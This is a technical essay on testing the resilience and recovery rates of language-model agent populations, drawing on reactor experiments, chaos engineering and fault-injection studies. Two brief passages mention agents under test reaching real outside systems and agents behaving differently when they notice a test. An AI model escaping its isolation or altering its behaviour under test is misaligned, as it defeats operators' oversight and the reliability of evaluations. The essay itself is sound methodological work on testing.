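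A year earlier, researchers at the same site had deliberately destroyed another reactor, BORAX-I. They had run more than 200 experiments in 14 months, gradually raising the power, and each time the water boiled and the chain reaction stopped before the fuel melted. In the last experiment they remotely ejected a control rod, and the reactor exploded more violently than its director had expected. The 200 recoveries had not shown how the reactor would respond to a larger shock. But BORAX-I was small and expendable, and the researchers had waited for the right wind and kept evacuation buses ready. Later researchers at the site also pushed test reactors far beyond normal operating conditions to find their limits.

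The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 also began with a test, but it fits the pattern less well because the operators were testing a backup power supply, not the stability of the reactor. They wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The test conditions, however, made the reactor very unstable. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the operators had withdrawn so many control rods that the remaining margin was equivalent to 8 rods, when the rules required at least 15, and they may not have known this.

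The disturbance was modest. Coolant flow fell by about 10% in the 36 seconds before an operator pressed the shutdown button, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Experts still disagree about whether the slowing pumps or the shutdown started the runaway. Control rods entering that type of reactor could briefly raise its power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Core Damage* describes the shutdown as having the opposite of its intended effect because of the conditions the operators had created for the test.

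On the second account, the emergency stop was the shock that caused the collapse. The test plan had a safety section, but the official Soviet report, quoted by Rippon in the magazine *Nuclear News*, said it was written "in a purely formal way". Anyone planning a recovery test should check that the preparations don't move the system closer to its tipping point, and that the procedure for stopping the test still works in the state the test creates.

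## Shock experiments on populations of language-model agents

Researchers have disturbed populations of language-model agents in several ways, and the populations often recovered quickly. But most of these experiments measured neither recovery rates at several levels of stress nor the size of the basin of attraction, so they do not show how close a population is to collapse. The few that estimated a basin did not apply pulses.

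### Unrelated text in a conversation

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of the same language model talk to one another without a task or topic. They converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The state variable was the distance between each block and the run's first block, where 0 means the same meaning. In 15 runs of 1,000 rounds, with five different models, the agents kept using new words, but their conversations stayed close in meaning to the first block, at an average distance of 0.19 over the last 500 rounds.

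In three further runs of 200 rounds, the researchers added a passage of unrelated text to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds. Each passage moved the conversation only temporarily, and outside these disturbances the average distance was 0.20. This is a fairly clean pulse, because the passages were not written into the agents' long-term memory. (The agents' replies to them presumably were, so a trace could have lingered.)

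Kong and colleagues did not fit a recovery rate, and their measurements were probably too coarse for one. They took one reading every ten rounds and applied a new pulse every 30, so each recovery has about three readings. If the relaxation time were three rounds, less than 4% of the gap would remain by the next reading, so it would be hard to distinguish from a relaxation time of one round.

They compare the conversation to an object at the bottom of an energy well, with a restoring force proportional to its displacement. This is testable because it implies that the displacement decays exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the pulse. Using passages of two different lengths and measuring every round would be enough to check this.

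The agents' influence on one another may also explain little of the recovery. A single copy responding repeatedly to its own output settled down in a similar way. Researchers measuring a population's stability should therefore run the same test on one agent alone and attribute only the difference to interaction.

Fast recovery is undesirable here because the researchers regard the narrow range of meaning as a failure. They tried 13 kinds of intervention to get the conversation out of it, including five settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Repeating the pulses at each temperature could have shown whether any setting weakened the pull back to the narrow state, but they didn't do this.

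### Removing and replacing agents

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested groups of 4 to 256 agents on more than 20,000 synthetic business and engineering tasks. Another language model graded each solution on a scale from 0.25 to 1. To test resilience, Dochkina took groups of 32 agents and removed a random agent, removed a "hub" agent, or switched a quarter of the agents to a different model. In all three cases, quality recovered within one iteration.

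The shocks may hardly have moved the state variable, so these results may not show strong resilience. In a separate series with fixed roles, average quality was 0.952 with 16 agents and 0.955 with 32. If halving the group causes no visible loss of quality, removing one agent from 32 should have no detectable effect. The hub was probably no different from any other agent, since the groups were fully connected and every agent had the same number of links.

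The shocks also weren't pulses unless the experimenter later put the removed agents back and restored the original models. If a group works just as well with 31 agents, that is useful to know, but it shows that the group coped with a press, not that it recovered from a pulse. The same distinction applies when fault-injection tools for ordinary software switch off a server and leave it off.

A recovery within one iteration sets only a lower limit on the recovery rate. If less than a tenth of the gap is left at the next reading, λ is at least 2.3 per iteration and could be far higher. The return to normal may also not be a recovery at all, because each iteration is a new task. A group that carries little over from one task to the next will return to normal at once, however close it is to failing.

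With another set-up in the same study, average quality fell from 0.948 on complicated multi-phase tasks to 0.614 on tasks with conflicting interests and incomplete information. Dochkina could have run a harder test by using task difficulty as a control parameter, applying the same shocks at each level, and looking for slower recovery on the harder tasks.

### Apples and over-harvesting

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares humans with GPT-4 agents in a game where players collect apples from a shared orchard of six trees. How fast apples grow back depends on how many are left. A tree that loses its last apple disappears permanently, so the whole orchard can collapse.

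The nine scenarios varied in the number and size of the shocks. The game removed apples at one, two or three moments, taking each apple on a tree that had more than one apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A program that harvested without restraint also played throughout, so every group faced a sustained disturbance (a press) as well as the sudden ones (pulses). Humans scored higher than the GPT-4 agents, whether or not the players could communicate. Communication improved the agents' scores considerably but made little difference to the humans' scores.

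These scores don't show that humans recovered faster. For each of four indicators, such as the number of apples, the score compares the disrupted run with a baseline. With the ratio averaged separately over the decline and the recovery, it is

$$\rho = \frac{t_d + \bar r_f\,\Delta t_f + \bar r_r\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

Here t_d is the time before the shock, Δt_f and Δt_r are the lengths of the decline and the recovery, and r̄_f and r̄_r are the average ratios during them. A run that matches the baseline scores 1. (The published formula has integrals in place of the averages, but then such a run would not score 1.)

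The score thus combines the depth of the loss with the speed of recovery. In a 250-step run with the shock at step 50, a group that loses half its apples and recovers at a rate of 0.05 per step scores 0.96. A group that loses a tenth and recovers at 0.01 per step scores 0.97, although it recovers at a fifth of the rate.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the same baseline for all groups because humans and language models behave differently even without shocks. This makes the groups comparable in one sense, but a group that always leaves more apples on the trees will score higher even if it responds to a shock in the same way as the others. The humans did leave more apples and trees than the agents.

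Every group also faced the scenarios in order from mildest to harshest, and both the humans and the agents could learn along the way. The scores of the agents without communication fell sharply as the scenarios got harder, which could reflect the size of the shocks or bad habits that the agents carried over in their memories.

The GPT-4 groups may have had no stable state to return to. They consistently used up the orchard before step 250, so the researchers ran a longer version, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, only with humans. To test recovery with this game, an experimenter would first need to find conditions under which the agents can sustain the orchard, perhaps by removing the over-harvesting program, and then lower the regrowth rate in steps.

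### Estimating the gap to the unstable population

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how far a population of agents is from collapse. In its simulated community, CIVA, residents work in three factories, and each must consume about one unit of resources a day to stay alive. They can also search for better work, give resources away, attack one another, merge factories and add new residents. The main experiments began with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values, such as benevolence, power or tradition.

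To look for tipping points, they started communities with 3, 6, 12, 18, 27 or 33 residents, recorded the daily changes in population, and estimated the average change at each population size. The average change is zero at two sizes, a stable one and a smaller, unstable one below which communities tend to die out. Dai and colleagues used a similar method to measure the gap between these two sizes in yeast.

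The researchers did this for an unmodified community and for communities in which each resident had a 50% chance of having a value removed. In an appendix, they also calculated the population's day-to-day autocorrelation. The relaxation times in the last column follow from the standard formula for white noise, λ = −ln(AC1).

| Value removed | Gap between stable and unstable population | Lag-one autocorrelation | Implied relaxation time, in days |
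|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |

The four communities rank in the same order on both measures. Those with narrower basins also seem to recover more slowly, as theory predicts near a fold. But the two measures change by different amounts. Without benevolence, the gap shrinks by 72% and the implied recovery rate by 54%. Without tradition, the gap grows by only 13%, while the implied recovery rate almost triples.

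The relaxation times are not very reliable because they were estimated passively, without applying a pulse. A population of a few dozen rarely changes much in one day, so its daily autocorrelation is close to 1 almost regardless of how it recovers. Communities that started far from the stable size also spent part of the run moving slowly towards it, which can look like slow recovery.

The longer lags don't fit a simple return either. Without tradition, the autocorrelation turned negative after eight to ten days, whereas an exponential return with a 23-day relaxation time would still leave it at about 0.7. The difference between 0.985 and 0.989 could also be due to chance. The analysis used 5,320 pairs of days for each community, and even if these came from one long, stable record, the standard error would be about 0.002.

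The gap is more convincing evidence because it comes from communities that actually grew or died out. Zhang and colleagues call it the distance to a fold bifurcation, but it is measured in residents, so it doesn't directly show how much further conditions could worsen. The square-root law gives a rough estimate of that. If the gap was 19.0 when no residents lacked benevolence and 5.4 when half did, it would reach zero when 54% did. The same calculation for power gives 77%.

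Another experiment in the study provides a partial check on these estimates. Starting with 25 residents each time, the researchers removed each value from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the community. When they removed benevolence, the average population over the run dropped abruptly at around 25%, well before the estimated fold. Noise can tip a community before it reaches the fold, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate. When they removed power, outcomes fluctuated strongly at around 75%, close to the estimate, but with only five levels tested, this could easily be a coincidence.

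It is also unclear what creates the unstable population size. Small yeast populations lacked shared sugar, but CIVA's production rule doesn't penalize small groups in this way. A factory with n workers runs at an efficiency of

$$\eta(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

and the workers share its output equally. With these settings, η(n)/n falls steadily as n increases, so each worker in a given factory always gets more when there are fewer of them. The threshold must therefore come from something else, such as attacks, too few newcomers or a failure to merge factories. Knowing which would help an experimenter decide what to disturb.

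A community that starts with 12 residents may behave differently from one that has just shrunk from 25 to 12. The survivors would have alliances, grudges and memories of the loss, and perhaps depleted resources. Density describes most of the relevant state of a yeast population, but the number of residents is only one part of the state of an agent population. Removing residents from an established community would show whether the unstable size is the same after a real shock.

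Zhang and colleagues repeated parts of the study with a Mistral model and compared communities with and without benevolence at a starting size of 100. The overall patterns were similar, but they warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

### Fluctuations as a sign of fragile agreement

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, used a method from the physics of magnets. Agents sat on a square grid, each holding the answer "yes" or "no". At each step, a randomly chosen agent learned the answers of its four neighbours and chose its own answer again. The grids had 100 to 1,225 agents, all running on one of three small open models, with at least six runs per setting. The control parameter was the sampling temperature.

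De Nobili measured susceptibility, which in physics describes how strongly a system responds to a small push. It was calculated from the variation in the level of agreement m, which is 1 if all agents are on one side, −1 if all are on the other, and 0 if they are evenly split:

$$\chi = \frac{N}{T}\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle |m| \rangle^2\right)$$

Susceptibility peaked at a temperature of about 0.2 for Phi-4-mini, 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1, and 1.0 to 1.2 for Mistral. De Nobili interprets the peak as the temperature at which a small disturbance could most easily change the group's opinion.

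In a system at equilibrium, the size of the fluctuations predicts the response to a push. De Nobili found signs that these populations are not at equilibrium, and no one disturbed the agents to check whether the prediction still holds. The averages also combine two sets of runs, one with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped to offset the models' bias toward one word.

For Mistral, this pooling could explain most of the peak. At a temperature of 1.2, m was about 1 in the normal runs and −0.5 in the swapped ones. Even if m never fluctuated within any run, the difference between the two sets would give a susceptibility of 64 for 1,225 agents. The highest value reported for that grid was about 80. So the peak may be a poor guide to how a single population would respond.

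A more useful result is the separation of each agent's own preference from the influence of its neighbours. De Nobili fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2(h + Jk)$$

where k is the number of neighbours answering "yes" minus the number answering "no". The preference h was much larger than the neighbours' influence J in all three models. For Llama 3.1 at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. For Phi-4-mini, J was close to zero at every temperature. The agents mostly agreed because they had the same preference, and not because they persuaded one another.

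The fitted equation also predicts what a pulse test would find. If clusters of neighbours with the same answer are ignored, the recovery rate is

$$\lambda \approx 1 - 4J(1 - m^2)$$

per sweep, which is the time in which each agent answers once on average. If J is zero, λ is 1 at every temperature, because a flipped agent simply returns to its usual answer the next time it is asked. Phi-4-mini should therefore recover just as fast at its susceptibility peak as anywhere else. Llama 3.1 should also recover at a rate close to 1 at the lowest temperature, since m is almost 1 there and the second term nearly vanishes.

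With no preference and a J of 0.2, λ would be only about 0.2. A pulse test could therefore distinguish a group whose members depend on one another from one whose members merely think alike. An operator could flip a tenth of the answers and check whether the group recovers more slowly than isolated agents do.

### Committed minorities

Another way to test a population is to add agents that never adopt its convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a game in which pairs try to choose the same name, until the whole population shared a convention. They then added committed agents, which always chose a different name. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

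The committed agents are a press, so the share that overturns the convention is a tipping point and doesn't equal the largest one-off shock that the convention could survive. A simple model shows how different the two can be. Suppose that in each round an agent looks at two others and switches if both use the other name. If a share p is committed to the new name and X is the total share using it, then

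$$\frac{dX}{dt} = (1-X)X^2 - (X-p)(1-X)^2$$

A one-off shock without committed agents has to convert half the population before the new name takes over. When there are committed agents, the old convention disappears once p reaches about 17.2%. The table shows the cases in between.

| Committed share p | Share using the new name at rest | Further one-off conversions needed to tip the population | Recovery rate λ, per round |
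|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% of agents | 1.00 |
| 10% | 11.5% | 32% | 0.57 |
| 15% | 20% | 17.5% | 0.28 |
| 17% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.07 |

Real language models won't follow this rule exactly, but recovery should slow down in a similar way if their conventions have a fold.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies applied the same small pulse at several distances from a known threshold and compared the recovery rates. The convention game would suit this test because its control parameter is easy to set and a collapse does no harm.

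The experimenter would first raise the committed share in expendable copies of the population until the old convention collapses. She would repeat this often enough to locate the threshold and see how much it varies by chance. Next, she would choose at least four committed shares below the threshold, let a population settle at each, and copy each settled population many times. In half of the copies, she would switch a few uncommitted agents to the new name once, also replacing the old name in their memories, and then let them respond freely. The other copies would serve as controls.

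She would then fit λ at each share, extend a straight line through the λ² values to zero, and compare the result with the known threshold. In the simple model, the rates at committed shares of 10% and 15% give an estimated threshold of 16.6%, compared with the actual 17.2%. She would also measure the basin by applying larger conversions to other copies and recording which ones never return.

With 400 agents and a committed share of 15%, the share using the new name would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points in the simple model. A pulse of 20 agents would be about three standard deviations and would cover less than a third of the distance to the ridge. By the earlier estimate, following 27 copies of the population for three relaxation times would measure λ to within 10%. If each agent responds once per round, this would take about 120,000 calls to the language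 model, and the controls would take the same number again, which is affordable. De Nobili's study used about a billion calls, though with very short prompts.

The experiment should include a population without a threshold, to see how often the method raises a false alarm. De Nobili's grid of Phi-4-mini agents would be suitable. Raising the temperature changes how much they agree, but if they really ignore their neighbours, their recovery rate should stay at about 1 per sweep. If it appeared to fall, the measurement would be faulty.

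The experimenter could also apply a second kind of stress, such as shortening the agents' memories, and check whether a given recovery rate still corresponds to the same basin width. In yeast it didn't, and the relationship could change even more in language-model agents, because changing their prompts or memories can alter both how they respond to one another and what they prefer on their own.

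## How an operator could test an agent system

Some software companies already disturb their live systems on purpose to check that the service survives when one part fails. An operator of agents could turn this into a recovery test by also timing the return to normal and repeating the test at several loads.

### Deliberate faults in live software

This practice is called chaos engineering. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe it as experimenting on a network of computers to gain confidence that it can cope with trouble while serving real customers. Netflix, where they worked, runs a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. The engineers judge the damage by how many customers start a video each second, a number that rises and falls predictably over the day.

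*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how Netflix limits the harm from its experiments. In one example, Netflix makes the service that remembers where viewers stopped watching fail for 1% of users, and uses another 1% as a control group. Each group gets its own small set of servers. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region. They run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, and the platform stops them automatically if they harm too many customers.

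This set-up has most of what a recovery test needs, including a control group and a state variable that the platform counts every second. But Netflix compares the two groups only while the fault lasts, and the platform then removes both sets of servers, so nobody times a recovery. Engineers would have to keep the servers running after the fault ends and fit λ to the state variable's return to normal. They could repeat the test at quiet and busy times of day to see how load affects λ.

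Limiting the disturbance to 1% of the system protects customers, but the test can miss a tipping point that occurs only when most of the system is impaired at once. The disturbed servers can still rely on the healthy ones, much as a small clearing in a salt marsh refills from the plants around it.

### What fault tests for agents score

Since 2025, researchers have built similar tools for language-model agents. Most score how well the agents do their tasks, and none fits a recovery rate.

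In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran 1,280 trials in which single agents booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets or placed orders. Some of their tools temporarily timed out, returned incomplete data or refused requests. (Gupta's λ is the intensity of these faults, not a recovery rate.) Simple agents overcame 38 of 47 faults, and agents that reflect on their mistakes overcame 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The closest measure to a recovery time is the number of extra tool calls after a fault, which averaged 1.2 for the simple agents and 1.8 for the reflecting agents.

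AgentChaos, a tool that tampers with the language model's replies, offers 65 fault settings. Some are pulses, such as a single failed reply or a burst of three, and others are presses, such as a failure on every call. Its project page reports that, on one set of programming tasks, the share solved at the first attempt fell by 49 percentage points for a system that passes work down a pipeline and by 19 for one whose agents hold a conversation. These figures are averages over the fault settings, so they don't measure recovery from brief faults separately from endurance of lasting ones.

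The same problem affects *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), which based its mix of faults on problems that software developers had reported publicly. The average task score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, but 91% of the faults were permanent, so the result mostly shows how agents perform when a tool stays broken.

Other studies disturb whole groups of agents. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) shut agents down at random and scrambled their instructions and messages. Their own system detects and replaces failing agents. On one set of programming tasks, random shutdowns lowered its accuracy only from 75% to 71%, while the accuracy of MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent system, fell from 71% to 7%. Replacing agents clearly helps, but a score for the finished task doesn't show how many steps the group took to recover.

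In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Under these faults, groups with a flat structure completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for groups that worked in sequence or in a hierarchy. The flat groups did better mainly when an agent could get the missing information by another route. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, so an operator who only counts error messages would miss them.

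Tracing tools, which record each step the agents take, come closer to a recovery test. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets an operator run a task normally, repeat it with a fault and compare the two records. In ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, delaying a single message by one second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average. The median was 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for most of that average.

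Ordinary variation between runs may also explain part of it. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 faulty runs with a fault-free run on the same input. When they delayed some messages between agents by 15 seconds, the measured difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds across systems. With noise of that size, a single pair of runs is weak evidence about the effect of a one-second delay.

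To estimate λ, these tools would need to apply a brief fault to a group with a continuing stream of tasks, then measure the same state variable many times as the group recovers. They would also need to repeat the test at several loads. Some of the tools already produce matched fault-free runs, which could serve as controls.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises operators of agents to inject faults at least monthly and to decide in advance how long recovery may take. But a fixed limit can hide the fact that recovery is getting slower. With a ten-minute limit, every test would still pass if recovery slowed from two minutes to eight over a year.

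### A protocol using copies

An operator who can copy the whole group could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a state variable that describes the group, such as the share of tasks that it completes correctly in each round.
2. Hold the load constant until this share settles, then save a snapshot of the group.
3. Start many copies from the snapshot, and disturb half of them briefly, for example with a burst of extra tasks.
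4. In each round, subtract the average of the disturbed copies from the average of the undisturbed ones, and fit λ to the shrinking gap.
5. Raise the load and repeat.

As in any recovery test, the operator should use a smaller pulse as recovery slows. All copies should run at the same time, so that a slowdown at the language model provider affects both halves and largely cancels out.

Tools for copying single agents improved quickly in 2026. *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps frozen copies of an agent's running programs in memory and can start a new copy from any of them within milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) also saves the state of outside services the agent has used, even if those services offer no way to do this. Other tools save less, such as *AgentRewind* (2026), which restores only the files it tracks in the agent's working folder, so a booking made on a website would remain after a restore.

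A group of agents is harder to copy than a single agent because the snapshot has to capture every agent at the same moment, along with any messages in transit. *Agent libOS* (2026) can copy an agent together with the agents it has started, and it deliberately discards pending model actions in the copies. This loss is itself a small disturbance, but it affects both the copies the operator disturbs and those left alone, so comparing them removes most of its effect.

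### An example with rising load

Suppose an operator tests a group of 100 agents at three loads, each expressed as a percentage of the tasks the group could complete per round if nothing went wrong. The recovery rates are invented.

| Load | Recovery rate λ, per round | Gap left after five rounds | λ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 14% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.316 | 21% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 37% | 0.04 |

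Each ten-point increase in load lowers λ² by 0.06, so the three values lie on a straight line, as expected before a fold. The line reaches zero near 87% load, which is the estimated threshold. A straight line through the last two values of λ itself would put the threshold at about 97%.

An operator could rarely determine from real measurements which law applies. A straight line between the rates at 60% and 80% gives 0.30 at 70%, only 5% below the measured 0.316. With a 10% error in each rate, the operator couldn't tell the two laws apart, and even a 2% error would be barely small enough to distinguish them.

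If the last two measured recovery rates could each be off by 10%, the fold could lie anywhere between about 84% and 95% load. An operator whose daily traffic peaks at 85% would not know whether the group was safe. Reducing the errors to 2% would narrow the range to between 86% and 88%, but would require measuring 25 times as many recoveries.

With copies of the system, the operator can check the estimate directly by holding some at 85%, 90% and 95% load and seeing which collapse. This finds the copies' threshold without any recovery rates. The rates are still useful because they show how quickly the group recovers at each distance from the threshold. The operator can compare them with the recovery rate of the live system, which nobody would want to push to collapse.

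The test is practical to run. By the earlier estimate, reaching 10% precision with pulses of three standard deviations takes at least 27 disturbed copies, each run for three relaxation times at each load. That adds up to 32 rounds across all loads. With another 27 undisturbed copies and one model call per agent per round, the whole series takes about 170,000 calls, plus some more to let the group settle at each load.

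### Backlogs with and without a tipping point

Recovery can slow as load rises even if the group has no second stable state. For example, if a single server handles requests in order and its clients never retry, the queue left by a burst shrinks at the rate requests are served minus the rate they arrive. At high load this difference is small, so the queue clears slowly, but it always clears as long as the load is below 100%.

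Retries can keep a system from recovering after a load spike. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. Clients who get no answer within 9 seconds try again, up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returned it to normal. Retries were still keeping the queue full 600 seconds later. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would clear in about 200 seconds.

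Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which the system stays in a bad state after the cause has gone. A group of agents could tip into a bad state in a similar way if unfinished work created further work. Alvaro and colleagues also calculated that the time their server takes to recover from a full queue rises rapidly as the settings approach the metastable range. That supports using slow recovery as a warning, although a full queue is a much larger shock than a recovery test would apply.

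The pattern of the decline helps to distinguish the two cases. For the server without retries, standard queueing theory gives a long-run recovery rate proportional to

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{\rho}\right)^2$$

where ρ is the load. This rate falls by 78% between 60% and 80% load, steeply at first and then more gently, whereas near a fold the rate falls gently at first and then steeply. An operator who assumed a fold and extended a line through the values of λ² at 70% and 80% would predict a collapse at 82%, although the queue remains stable up to 100%.

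Load may also be the wrong thing to vary. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) notes that some important metastable failures don't involve overload. For example, agents could keep passing on a false statement because each finds it in the others' notes. An operator could look for a threshold for this kind of failure by raising the share of wrong tool results instead of the load.

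### Agents that change between tests

An agent that keeps a record of an earlier fault may respond differently to the next one. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open language models and found that the way a failed tool call appears in the conversation affects what the model does next. Removing the failed call from the history caused serious errors in some models' decisions about when to stop. So an operator can't delete the traces of a disturbance and assume that the agents are back to normal. Starting every test from fresh copies avoids this problem. To see how much memory matters, the operator can disturb some copies twice and compare the two recoveries.

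If the provider updates the language model between the tests at 70% and 80% load, the difference in λ may come from the update. Running all the loads on the same day, or mixing their order, is safer. The operator also needs to repeat the whole series after each major update, because a new model can move the tipping point as well as change the speed of recovery.

The undisturbed copies show whether the group has a steady state. If their average drifts slowly, the operator can still measure the gap from that drifting average. But if some copies settle into good working habits and others into bad ones, there is no single normal level, and a fitted λ would describe none of them. The operator should then sort the copies by where they end up and check whether the pulse changed the number in each category.

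Agents may also behave differently if they notice that they are in a test, for example because of invented customers, repeated tasks or a clock that jumps back after a reset. Using recorded real tasks makes them less likely to notice. The operator can also compare how the state variable fluctuates in the copies and in the live group at the same load. If the live group's fluctuations are much larger or last much longer, the copies are probably a poor substitute.

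### From copies to the live system

Practitioners disagree about where to run such tests. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues argued for testing in production because a test environment never reproduces every aspect of it, including how real clients behave. AWS recommends testing in environments without real customers. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how practitioners use chaos engineering, found relatively few sources that discuss experiments in production, although running them there is one of the method's key principles.

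The lack of real customers in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, can be a serious gap when testing agents. Real customers who wait too long ask again or open a second request, and in the server example these retries made the collapse possible. If the simulated customers wait patiently, the sandbox could have no tipping point even though the live system has one. Rival agents that compete for the same limited service could have a similar effect to retrying customers, since each may send more requests as the service slows down.

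An operator could check whether the copies recover like the live system by applying the same small pulse to the copies and to a limited part of the live system at the same load. Suppose the copies recover at 0.316 per round at 70% load, as in the example, but the live group recovers at only 0.25. If λ² falls with load at the same pace in both, the live group is about 10 points from its tipping point instead of 17, so it would tip at around 80% load instead of 87%. However, if everything in the live system runs more slowly, λ will be lower even though the margin is the same. Timing how long the agents take to complete an ordinary task in both places would help rule this out.

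An operator could also run a trial with real people but limited consequences. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting, in both friendly and hostile ways, with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat service. The researchers looked for failures and did not time recoveries, but an operator could apply pulses in a similar setting.

An operator needs to check before any test that the agents are properly isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August 2026, describes how agents under test reached real outside systems that year.

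Operators who can't disturb their live system can use outages that happen anyway. If a model provider goes offline for ten minutes, the operator can time how long the group of agents takes to return to normal, and compare outages of similar length at different loads. Work piles up during an outage and customers try again afterwards, so the shock lasts longer than the outage. An outage also affects every agent that uses the same provider, so there is no undisturbed group for comparison unless some agents run on another provider's model. If staff restart the agents, the operator should record that the group did not recover by itself, because the recovery time then measures how fast the staff responded.

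Retiring a model is less useful for estimating λ. The group has to continue with a different model, so it doesn't return to its old state and there is no recovery time to measure. But if the operator moves the agents to the new model gradually, groups on the old and new models will run side by side for a while. The operator can then apply the same pulse to both to see how the change affects recovery before the old model is retired.
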